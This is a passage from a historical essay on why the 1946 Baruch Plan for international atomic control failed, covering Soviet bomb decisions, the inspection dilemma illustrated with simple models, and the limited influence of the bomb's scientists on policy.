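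The Americans were probably willing to give up the bomb in principle, but only so late that the offer was worth little. General Matthew Ridgway said at the August meeting that the United States should dispose of its bombs only after every country had shown good faith through every stage. Groves had calculated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If a treaty had taken effect at the start of 1947, the United States would have kept its bombs until at least 1952. The Soviet Union, which in fact had a bomb by 1949, would have had to stop work on it at the start.

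## Why the Soviet Union refused, and whether another offer could have worked

When Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, the Soviet Union had been working on a bomb at full speed for ten months. To accept, Stalin would have had to stop that work, let foreigners into his mines and factories, and trust the Americans to give up their own bombs several years later.

### The Soviet decision to build a bomb

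The Soviet bomb project was small until the end of the war. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory." Kurchatov knew from spies' reports how much bigger the American effort was.

Hiroshima changed this. According to Holloway, Stalin thought the Americans had used the bomb partly to limit Soviet gains in the Far East and to get the upper hand in the postwar settlement. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a new Special Committee. Its nine members included Kurchatov, as well as both the head of the state planning agency and one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party. The committee was to supervise everything from the search for uranium to the production of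 a bomb.

Baruch was in effect asking Stalin to let foreign inspectors see atomic work that he would not show most of his own government. No outside organization or person could interfere with the new Soviet atomic agency, or even ask about its work, without special permission. Its institutes and factories did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. Stalin also gave the project almost anything it might need, including the right to exploit uranium deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia as well as at home, and Beria was to organize more spying on foreign atomic work.

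On January 25, 1946, the day after the General Assembly created the UNAEC, Stalin met Kurchatov in the Kremlin for an hour. According to Kurchatov's notes, published in English by the Cold War International History Project (1994), Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. Stalin also wanted the scientists to live better, with their own country houses and cars. On June 21, a week after Baruch's speech and two days after Gromyko's reply, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) ordered the designers to develop two versions of the bomb, under the code name "Jet engine S."

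None of this proves that Stalin would have refused every offer, and the United States kept making bombs while it was proposing to give them up. But Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb before he saw any American plan, so he would have accepted a plan only if it was better for him than having his own bomb.

### What Stalin wanted from the talks

In the autumn of 1946 Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, was in New York for the General Assembly while Stalin was in Sochi. They corresponded in coded cables, with Stalin using the name Druzhkov. These cables are among the few records historians have of what the two men told each other in private about international control.

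The Soviet delegation wanted to ban the bomb but seemed to oppose checking whether anyone obeyed the ban. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, warned Molotov and Beria about this problem on October 12. He urged them to take a more active part in the UNAEC instead of conducting a "passive defense." Skobeltsyn was critical of the American plan himself, and Zaidi and Dafoe quote his prediction that an international control organization would in reality probably be American.

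On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else." He also proposed general disarmament, including a ban on the military use of atomic energy, but said nothing about control.

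On November 7, Molotov (1946) reported in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov* that American newspapers and diplomats were "bombarding" his proposals over this omission. He asked to add a call for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies.

Stalin (1946) agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030*. He wanted to treat atomic weapons separately from other arms. He wrote that inspectors' control over the atomic ban "can and should be constant," but that inspectors checking reductions in ordinary forces should leave once the reductions were complete, because staying longer was "not to our advantage." He would have preferred to take over an American proposal on inspection, attach it to the Soviet one and call the result a Russian-American proposal.

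It is hard to tell how seriously Stalin meant this. He had no obvious reason to mislead Molotov in a secret cable, so his approval of permanent atomic inspection is some evidence that he meant it. But Molotov had raised the matter because the Americans were embarrassing him. Neither man specified where the inspectors could go or mentioned stopping the Soviet bomb project. Molotov said only that the Soviet side would have to submit more specific proposals later. The inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

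The cables show more clearly that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to wording. In early December Stalin accepted an American draft resolution on disarmament as a basis for negotiation, provided Molotov could change some phrases. Molotov mainly wanted a more urgent call for the Security Council to act against atomic weapons. He got most of the changes he asked for, and the resolution passed unanimously on December 14. United Nations records from 1948 show that the Soviet delegation cited the resolution in the Security Council as part of the UNAEC's instructions to prohibit the bomb.

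According to the Wilson Center, Stalin wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. He therefore had good reason to criticize the Baruch Plan and offer a plausible alternative, whether or not he wanted an agreement. Gromyko, who had conducted the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb," and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, and Stalin did not tell his diplomats everything, but the orders of August 1945 and June 1946 support his account.

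### Why inspection was dangerous

Stalin might have had reason to refuse inspectors even if he had not wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that under any deal to limit weapons, inspectors must see enough that they would probably catch a cheat, but not learn so much that the inspected country becomes much easier to attack. When this transparency-security trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other.

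Their model has two countries, one that might secretly build a weapon and one that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two countries gain from a deal compared with having none. G is what the cheat gains from getting the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

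Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 20 percent, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The temptation is then 7, and the deal holds only if the watching country has at least a 62.5 percent chance of detecting secret work. In 1946 the Americans had no satellites and very little information from inside the Soviet Union, so their chance was surely much lower. Their aircraft detected the Soviet test in 1949, but by then the Soviet Union had the bomb.

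Inspectors might raise the chance of detection to 90 percent. But if their reports also make an attack easier, the watching country will want more in return for not attacking, which leaves less to reward the other country for complying. If S falls from 10 to 7 as a result, the left side comes to about 6.4 and the deal fails despite the high chance of detection.

The Soviet Union in 1946 was an extreme case, because it was closed to foreigners and American war planners were short of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that inspectors' reports on Soviet mines and plants could have helped the United States attack the bomb program before it succeeded. They also think openness could have destabilized Stalin's regime. Foreigners traveling freely would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country, as well as the labor camps, whose prisoners mined uranium and built atomic plants.

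The Americans had a milder form of the same problem. Inspectors at American storage sites would have discovered how few bombs there were. Britain had a similar worry in the early 1930s, when other countries were discussing inspections of armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty, who feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop relying on British protection.

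Coe and Vaynman's evidence about the Soviet Union dates from after the monopoly ended. In 1959 the Soviet government acknowledged at the United Nations that inspectors were necessary, but said that until disarmament was complete, others might use what inspectors learned against a country's security. According to a 1963 paper written for the American arms control agency, the main Soviet objection was military, since inspectors might identify targets.

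A simpler explanation for the refusal in 1946 is that Stalin was secretly building a bomb and did not want anyone to find it. But the Soviet Union kept resisting intrusive inspections for decades after everyone knew it had the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also note that in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they threatened none of its military secrets. Both explanations are probably right, and they reinforced each other in 1946 because the atomic plants Stalin most wanted to hide were also the ones the Americans would most have wanted to bomb.

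Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the most intrusive inspections and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles. An equivalent is hard to imagine in 1946, when the Authority would have had to survey an entire country for uranium.

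### What refusing was worth

Even if inspection had been safe, the deal would still have had to be more attractive to the Soviet Union than building its own bomb. The appeal of building one depended mainly on how long it would take.

As an illustration, suppose that Soviet leaders look 20 years ahead. Parity with the United States is worth 3 a year to them, and being the inferior power costs 5 a year. If they refuse the deal and catch up after t years, the total is

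3 × (20 − t) − 5 × t = 60 − 8t

Each extra year of waiting lowers the value of refusal by 8. The table uses some estimates from the time, but the values are again invented.

| Years to catch up | Who expected roughly this | Value of refusing | A deal must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The Soviet government's schedule in June 1946 | 18.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 5 = 48 | 2.4 a year |
| 4 | Bush and Conant | 16 × 3 − 4 × 5 = 28 | 1.4 a year |
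| 15 | The Joint Chiefs, for a country without foreign machinery | 5 × 3 − 15 × 5 = −60 | −3 a year |
| 20 | Groves | 0 × 3 − 20 × 5 = −100 | −5 a year |

If Groves was right, almost any deal was better for the Soviet Union than refusing, so the United States could demand a lot. If the Soviet schedule was right, only a deal nearly as good as parity was worth accepting. The two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same offer was generous.

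The example also shows why the stages mattered. Suppose the deal ends in a world where nobody has the bomb, which is worth 3 a year to the Soviet Union, the same as parity. If the Americans keep their bombs for the first five years, as Groves calculated they would, the deal is worth 15 × 3 − 5 × 5 = 20. A country that expects to catch up in four years gets 28 by refusing. If the Americans give up their bombs after two years, the deal is worth 44, which is more than 28 but still less than the 48 under the Soviet schedule.

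The example leaves out several things that should have made Stalin more interested in an agreement. The bomb was very expensive, and one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the Soviet program cost more than the American one. The United States might also have attacked before the Soviet bomb was finished. And a first test did not bring parity. Holloway reports that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on November 1, 1949, and for a third on December 28, when the Americans had about 170. The example also leaves out reasons for Stalin to refuse, including the dangers of inspection and the possibility that the Americans would keep their bombs despite an agreement.

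It also treats a world where both countries have bombs as equal to one where neither does. Stalin arguably should have preferred a world without bombs, because his army would then have been the strongest in Europe, as American officers feared. But he would have had to believe that the Americans could not quickly rebuild their bombs, and they would still have had the experience and probably the plants to do so.

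### The talks from 1947 to 1949

The negotiations went on for almost three years after Baruch resigned. In June 1947 Gromyko finally described the inspections he had in mind. Countries would still own their atomic mines and plants, but an international commission would visit these periodically and could investigate further if it suspected a violation. This was a real advance on his proposal of the year before. Most UNAEC members still found it inadequate, mainly because periodic visits to known plants would not reveal secret ones. In May 1948 the UNAEC reported that it had reached an impasse.

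That autumn the Soviet Union, which had previously wanted a ban on the bomb first, offered to let the ban and a treaty on control take effect at the same time. This offer partly answered the American objection that disarmament would come before inspection, but it did not change what inspectors would be allowed to see.

The majority also wanted quotas on how much atomic material each country could produce, so that none would have much more than its rivals if the system collapsed. In November 1948 the Soviet government approved the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which instructed Soviet delegates not to refuse to discuss quotas, but to remember that discussing them did not mean accepting them. The Soviet government held that quotas were no use without a ban on atomic weapons.

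Diplomats often receive instructions to discuss something without agreeing to it, so the directive doesn't prove bad faith. But the first large Soviet reactor had started that June. If Stalin was only waiting for his bomb, he lost nothing by continuing the talks, and doing so made it harder to blame him for ending them.

On November 4, 1948, the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan and asked the UNAEC's six permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Canada) to keep looking for an agreement. In that day's debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), one speaker said there would be an agreement if the Soviet Union put humanity above "national sovereignty and national egoism." The speaker placed the whole responsibility on Moscow and did not suggest that the majority might change its plan.

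The six began their consultations in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. They approved the United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) on October 24, a month after Truman announced the test. They were still far apart, and attached a British list of topics with Soviet amendments. In January 1950 the Soviet Union walked out in a dispute over which government should represent China.

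### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have produced an agreement. The obstacles they identify are the order of the plan's stages, the dangers of inspection, the lack of real support in either government, and the quarrels over Europe and Iran. They call the failure overdetermined because removing one obstacle would have left the others in place.

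They also say the obstacles were related, which complicates this argument. For example, some Americans had little enthusiasm for international control because they did not expect inspection to work. A safer form of inspection might therefore have won over some of these skeptics as well as reassuring Moscow. But it would not have changed Stalin's wish for a bomb, which was probably enough by itself to prevent an agreement.

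Craig and Radchenko blame both governments for the failure. In their account, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, and neither country was prepared for the total cooperation that safety now required. They argue that partial measures would have protected no one. The historian Barton Bernstein reached a similar conclusion in *The Quest for Security* (1974), writing that neither country was ready to take the risks that the other required.

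The point about partial measures is persuasive for 1946, when total cooperation was necessary mainly because there were so few bombs. The largest stockpile in the world was nine, and a country that hid five could have had a decisive advantage. Later, when each side had thousands of weapons, a few hidden ones mattered much less.

Other writers put more of the blame on the American offer. Wallace wanted the Americans to commit to dates or conditions for giving up their bombs, and Acheson thought the demand about the veto was pointless and would put the Soviets off. In 1948 the British physicist Patrick Blackett argued that the Soviet Union needed atomic power more than the United States did, and that the American plan would let an authority with a Western majority decide how much of it the Soviets could have.

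Better terms would have removed some good Soviet arguments and might have given the Americans useful information. In November 1946, when Stalin approved inspection in his cables, the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet official that Truman was interested in atomic control and that he would like to see Stalin. Asking privately which places inspectors could visit would have been a good test of what Stalin meant. But Gromyko's 1947 proposal suggests that the answer would have disappointed the Americans. It offered much less access than they thought necessary, even though the veto was by then less of an obstacle.

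Another view is that the approach came too late. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin discussing how to control it before anyone had used it. They refused. Historian Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) treats their decision to keep the bomb an Anglo-American secret as one of the important choices of the war. Truman had another opportunity at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, but he told Stalin only that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon.

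The timing does help this argument. When Bohr made his proposal, Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support, so Stalin had much less invested in a bomb and less reason to expect one soon. By the time Stimson proposed a direct approach to Moscow in September 1945, the Special Committee had existed for three weeks. An early approach would also have shown some trust while giving away little, since Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project.

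But in 1944 the Americans had no bomb to bargain with and were not certain they would get one. Until Hiroshima, Stalin did not take the weapon seriously enough to give Kurchatov what he wanted. He could have used the information to start his crash program a year earlier. He might have accepted some limits in return for a share in the project, but nothing he wrote or ordered suggests it.

Those who believe there was a real chance of agreement therefore think the Americans might have secured it by talking to Stalin before Hiroshima, or by setting a date for disarming and dropping the demand about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have taken much larger changes, such as a Soviet government willing to be the junior power, less conflict over Europe and Asia, two countries of roughly equal military strength, or leaders who worried far more about an arms race. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests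 that a way to watch Soviet factories from outside the country might also have made agreement possible. Satellites later made some agreements possible without inspectors, but the first satellites were more than a decade away.

The evidence suggests that, after August 1945, Truman probably could not have made an offer that both the Senate and Stalin would have accepted. A better offer might still have been worth making, because Stalin would have had to accept it or explain more clearly why he refused.

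## How much say the scientists who built the bomb had

The government owned the bomb, so even if the US lead had given Truman influence over Stalin, the scientists who built the bomb could have shaped the rules only by influencing Truman. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, many of them believed that their work on the bomb gave them a right to help decide how to use it.

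Some of the scientists met ministers, senators and presidents, but those meetings count as influence only if officials did something as a result that they would not have done anyway.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British soon told him about the bomb project. The project could have managed without him, but the British thought his reputation would give them more influence with the Americans. His reputation also gained him the friendship of Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and the attention of Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who could talk to Roosevelt.

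Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready. He thought control would require every country to be open about its industry and military preparations, and that the Soviets were more likely to agree to this if an ally consulted them early. He warned in a memorandum for Roosevelt, quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), that any temporary advantage might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security."

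Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Bohr, who was always hard to follow, hardly managed to speak. Roosevelt talked with him at length in August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged.

A few weeks later, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb, though Bohr had not suggested this. It also called for enquiries into his activities. On September 22 Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, whether people trusted Bohr. Bush believed that Bohr's ideas included using the bomb as a threat against Germany and having Britain and America keep the peace by controlling it together, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). This was close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. The next day Bush and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet, according to Bush's *Memorandum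 to Dr. Conant* (1944), but Bohr never got to speak with Roosevelt again.

Bush had a much stronger official position than Bohr but did not have much more influence. He learned at the same meeting that Roosevelt had been discussing postwar atomic policy with Churchill without first consulting him or Stimson. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would harm relations with the Soviet Union, but he did not say so because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room.

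Bohr may have had some influence later. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Stimson received Bohr's memoranda. One of them warned that a late approach to other countries might look like "an attempt at coercion," and Stimson told Truman something very similar that September. Stimson could have reached this view on his own, and Truman did not follow his advice.

### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

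By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to make plutonium in reactors, had solved most of its major problems. According to the CERN Courier, its scientists began to discuss what would happen after the war. They had more time to think about policy than the scientists at Los Alamos, who were still working frantically on the bomb itself, but the government also needed them less.

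James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning refugee from Germany, joined the Chicago laboratory on the condition that, if the Americans got the bomb first, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level. Few other scientists bargained for influence before they did the work.

In June 1945 a committee of seven chaired by Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that after a surprise attack on Japan, other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban the weapon. It also argued that if a ban was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and use the time to increase its lead, because an arms race would start in earnest the morning after the first demonstration.

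Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he had to leave it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticizing the committee for overlooking the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read either the report or the note. Once the work was finished, Franck had no way to enforce the bargain he had made when the project needed him.

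The government preferred to hear from a panel of four senior scientists, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer. The panel advised the Interim Committee, the group under Stimson that was considering how to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that officials created the panel partly to calm discontented scientists. On June 16, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel rejected a demonstration. It saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. But the Interim Committee had already recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used without warning. The panel made that recommendation easier to defend, but there is little sign that it changed anything.

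The panel's other recommendation is a better test of its influence. Early in June the Interim Committee had wanted to keep the bomb secret until after the attack on Japan, and Truman and Stimson had agreed to stall if the Soviets asked about it. The panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China before the attack and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. The panel persuaded the committee to move some way toward this view, and on June 21 the committee advised Truman to mention the weapon at Potsdam. He mentioned it to Stalin in a casual remark and did not propose any cooperation.

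### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Six years later he drafted the letter to Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped start American work on the bomb. He had no position in any bomb project at the time. By 1945 he was chief physicist in Chicago, but he could not get his views to the president. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, refused to pass on his memorandum.

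In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had made public in detail. It argued that the American lead brought with it an "obligation of restraint," and that if the United States ignored this obligation, it would find it harder to bring the new weapons under control.

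Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Compton gave it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. One of Stimson's assistants then filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying scientists had no business meddling in politics in this way.

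Groves was also trying to build a case against Szilard. In a July 4 letter, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945), he asked Churchill's scientific adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important," probably to retaliate against them. Most of the signers stopped working on weapons, some because they could not get clearance and others because they did not want to continue.

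Szilard had more success with a president as an outsider than as an insider, but his requests were very different. In 1939 he was warning Roosevelt about a weapon that Germany might build, while in 1945 he was asking Truman to hold back one that the United States had spent about two billion dollars on. Secrecy made the second request harder, because he could not appeal to the public or to most members of Congress.

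### The campaign for civilian control

Once the public knew about the bomb, the scientists could campaign openly, and they won a major victory. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped write. The bill would have let military officers run the new atomic agency in some circumstances, and people who shared atomic information could have faced up to five years in prison. The House committee held one day of hearings, at which Groves and Bush supported the bill.

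Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and other sites went to Washington to fight the May-Johnson bill. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large labor federation among their allies. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The committee considering the bill added a second day of hearings, Truman eventually withdrew his support, and Senator McMahon's more open bill took its place.

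The most senior scientists had not led this campaign. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had considered the Army's bill acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The campaigners lobbied Congress and talked to the press, as outsiders ordinarily do, but people listened to them because they had made the bomb, so taking part had given them some influence. The government also still needed their skills, and Szilard warned Congress that harsh secrecy rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

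Congress later added strict secrecy and a role for the military to McMahon's bill. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* concludes that these changes thwarted some of the scientists' goals but left civilian control in place. That was a real achievement, but it did not settle how many weapons there would be. Hewlett and Duncan describe an angry 1948 letter in which Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained that the commission was too afraid of conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

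The scientists also campaigned for international control. In 1946 Einstein lent his name to a drive to raise $1 million for public education about atomic energy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) judges the scientists naive for assuming that people who knew the facts would act on them. American public opinion also could not make Stalin admit inspectors. Szilard tried to write to Stalin directly but could not get permission under the Logan Act, which restricts private diplomacy, so he published his appeal as *To Stalin*.

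### Oppenheimer as an adviser

The scientists came closest to shaping international rules through the board of consultants that wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal chaired the board, but Oppenheimer was the only physicist among its five members, and the others depended on him to explain what was dangerous. Officials would probably not have come up with his ideas on their own.

Bohr thought the consultants had not emphasized openness enough. He also complained that their report called for action, whereas making the bomb had itself been an action.

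Oppenheimer lost control of the plan when Truman gave it to Baruch. The consultants had finished their work, and the government could change it as it liked. Oppenheimer resented Baruch's changes and turned down an offer to be his chief scientific adviser, and Baruch relied on Tolman instead. Oppenheimer may have been wrong about some of the changes. Wellerstein considers many of them astute, because later treaties raised the same questions about inspections and violations that Baruch had wanted to settle in advance.

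In 1947 Oppenheimer became chairman of the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission asked the committee about a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan.

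All eight members at the October meeting opposed the crash program. They thought the weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians in huge numbers, and they doubted that the existing design would work. Six wanted the United States never to build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead.

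Truman decided in January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs and Senator McMahon wanted it, and Truman feared the Soviets would build one first. The advisers had expertise, a legal right to be heard and a unanimous recommendation, but they could not stop the program by refusing to help, because Teller and other physicists were eager to do the work. The advisers' technical doubts were justified, since the 1949 design did not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach in 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb the next year.

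Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952. In 1954 a security board voted two to one to revoke his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, citing "defects of character," as McMillan (2018) recounts in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Both dissenters were scientists. One was Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report.

The charges against Oppenheimer included his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* also traces official suspicion of him to his work on the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Some of his enemies held his advice against him, and without a clearance he could no longer see the secrets he needed to keep advising.

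### Rotblat and the outsiders

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he left. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for going. His departure had no noticeable effect on the project.

Over the next few years, Oppenheimer had far more access to officials than Rotblat did. But Rotblat had no American clearance to lose and could say what he liked. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His career suggests that a scientist could leave the project without giving up influence forever, although his time at Los Alamos probably made people take him more seriously.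 Einstein is a clearer example of an outsider, since he never worked at any of the project's laboratories. He could attract attention and money, but he did not get international control either.

The outsiders with the most influence on American policy were politicians and their allies. Senator Vandenberg knew much less about the bomb than Bohr or Franck, but he could help defeat a treaty, and he got his assurances from Truman in a single visit.

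Zaidi and Dafoe are more positive about the scientists. They conclude that technical experts have "significant power to shape proposals and policy," even if opponents call them naive. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, draws a similar lesson for people who develop AI and argues that their influence gives them a moral and political responsibility.

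There is a strong case that the scientists who built the bomb influenced the proposals for controlling it. Bohr raised international control with Roosevelt and Churchill before the bomb existed, and Oppenheimer helped turn a vague hope into a plan that governments could debate. At the Pugwash conferences, Soviet and American scientists later worked through problems such as how to detect secret nuclear tests, which contributed to the 1963 test ban. The scientists had much less power over which proposals governments chose, except in the fight over civilian control of atomic energy.

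The scientists might have had more say if they had asked for it earlier. In 1943 and 1944 the government could not easily have replaced them, but most were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first, so they were unlikely to threaten to stop work. After the war, many left Los Alamos, and their departure probably did more to slow bomb production than any of their petitions. But they left to go back to their universities, and they did not ask the government for anything in exchange for staying.

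## What the lead did obtain, and which rules came after it ended

The monopoly brought the United States some influence, though not enough to get the Soviet Union to sign a treaty. Most governments at the United Nations adopted an American plan, and the bomb made American leaders more willing to promise to defend Western Europe. Governments agreed on lasting nuclear rules only later. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, limited nuclear testing in 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. By then the Soviet Union had bombs too, although the United States still had many more.

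### Votes at the United Nations

On November 4, 1948, the UN General Assembly endorsed the plan that most UNAEC members had developed from the American proposals. The vote was 40 to 6 with 4 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In its resolution, *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the Assembly called the plan the "necessary basis" for effective control.

Canada had proposed the resolution, but a Yugoslav delegate complained that everything in it was already in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *157th plenary meeting* (1948), he also predicted that adopting it would not end the deadlock. He was largely right on both points. Nearly two years after Baruch resigned, the delegates were still working from American ideas. A speaker in a later General Assembly debate called the result "the United Nations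 plan."

The monopoly probably helped the Americans set this agenda. They knew better than anyone else how to make a bomb, so they also knew best which mines and plants a control system would have to cover. They had the only bombs to give up, so any serious discussion had to start with what they would accept. Their agenda also affected Moscow slightly, since the American emphasis on inspection embarrassed Soviet diplomats into proposing some inspection of their own.

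The bomb had less to do with the size of the majority. In the same session, the Assembly passed a resolution on Greece by 47 votes to 6 and one on Korea by 48 to 6. The United States could count on a large majority on most Cold War questions. It still had that majority in December 1950, more than a year after the Soviet test, when the UN General Assembly's *International control of atomic energy* (1950) passed by 47 votes to 5.

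American diplomats did not expect the vote to change Soviet policy. In instructions from June 1948, the US State Department called a Soviet vote for the plan in the Security Council "unlikely." If the Soviets vetoed it, a friendly delegation would propose sending the UNAEC's reports to the Assembly, and the Americans would argue that this was a procedural matter, which no country could veto. But the Assembly could only recommend a plan, not force any country to join it. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the UNAEC's working committee decided by 8 votes to 2 in June 1949 that further study was useless until its permanent members had found a basis for agreement.

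### Promises to allies

In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which committed them to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The treaty put Western Europe under American protection and gave the United States allies who depended on it. Holloway argues that the bomb made the Americans more confident and more willing to take on such commitments.

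The bomb was only one reason for the treaty. The Berlin blockade had frightened Western governments, and the United States would have had a strong interest in Western Europe even without atomic weapons. American war plans still assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of the continent. But a country can more easily promise to defend an ally if it has a weapon the enemy fears, even if its army would have to retreat first.

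Depending on the American bomb also made some allies want their own. Britain hoped that a bomb would help it influence the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union. France wanted a say in decisions that could determine its survival. In 1958 its leader, Charles de Gaulle, proposed that France, Britain and the United States make joint decisions on global security, but President Eisenhower offered only regular consultations. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

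Britain's experience supports part of the claim that building a technology brings influence. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries in 1946. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 Congress allowed the government to work closely with countries that had made "substantial progress" on their own. The two governments then began designing weapons together and coordinating their plans for using them. Although Britain was the third country to build a bomb, doing so gave it access to a friendly country's weapons program, which is different from getting a rival to accept rules.

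### The lead after the monopoly

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the monopoly, but the United States kept a very large lead. The figures for 1952 and 1960 come from Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, and those for 1962 from Holloway.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 1,200 | 50 | 24 to 1 |
| 1960 | 18,700 | 1,700 | 11 to 1 |
| 1962 | 27,000 | 3,300 | 8 to 1 |

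The United States also led in missiles that could reach the other country. In 1962 it had 203 land-based intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had 36. But 36 missiles with hydrogen warheads could have destroyed many American cities, and the larger American force would not have protected them. The United States could no longer expect to fight a nuclear war without terrible losses at home.

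### The International Atomic Energy Agency

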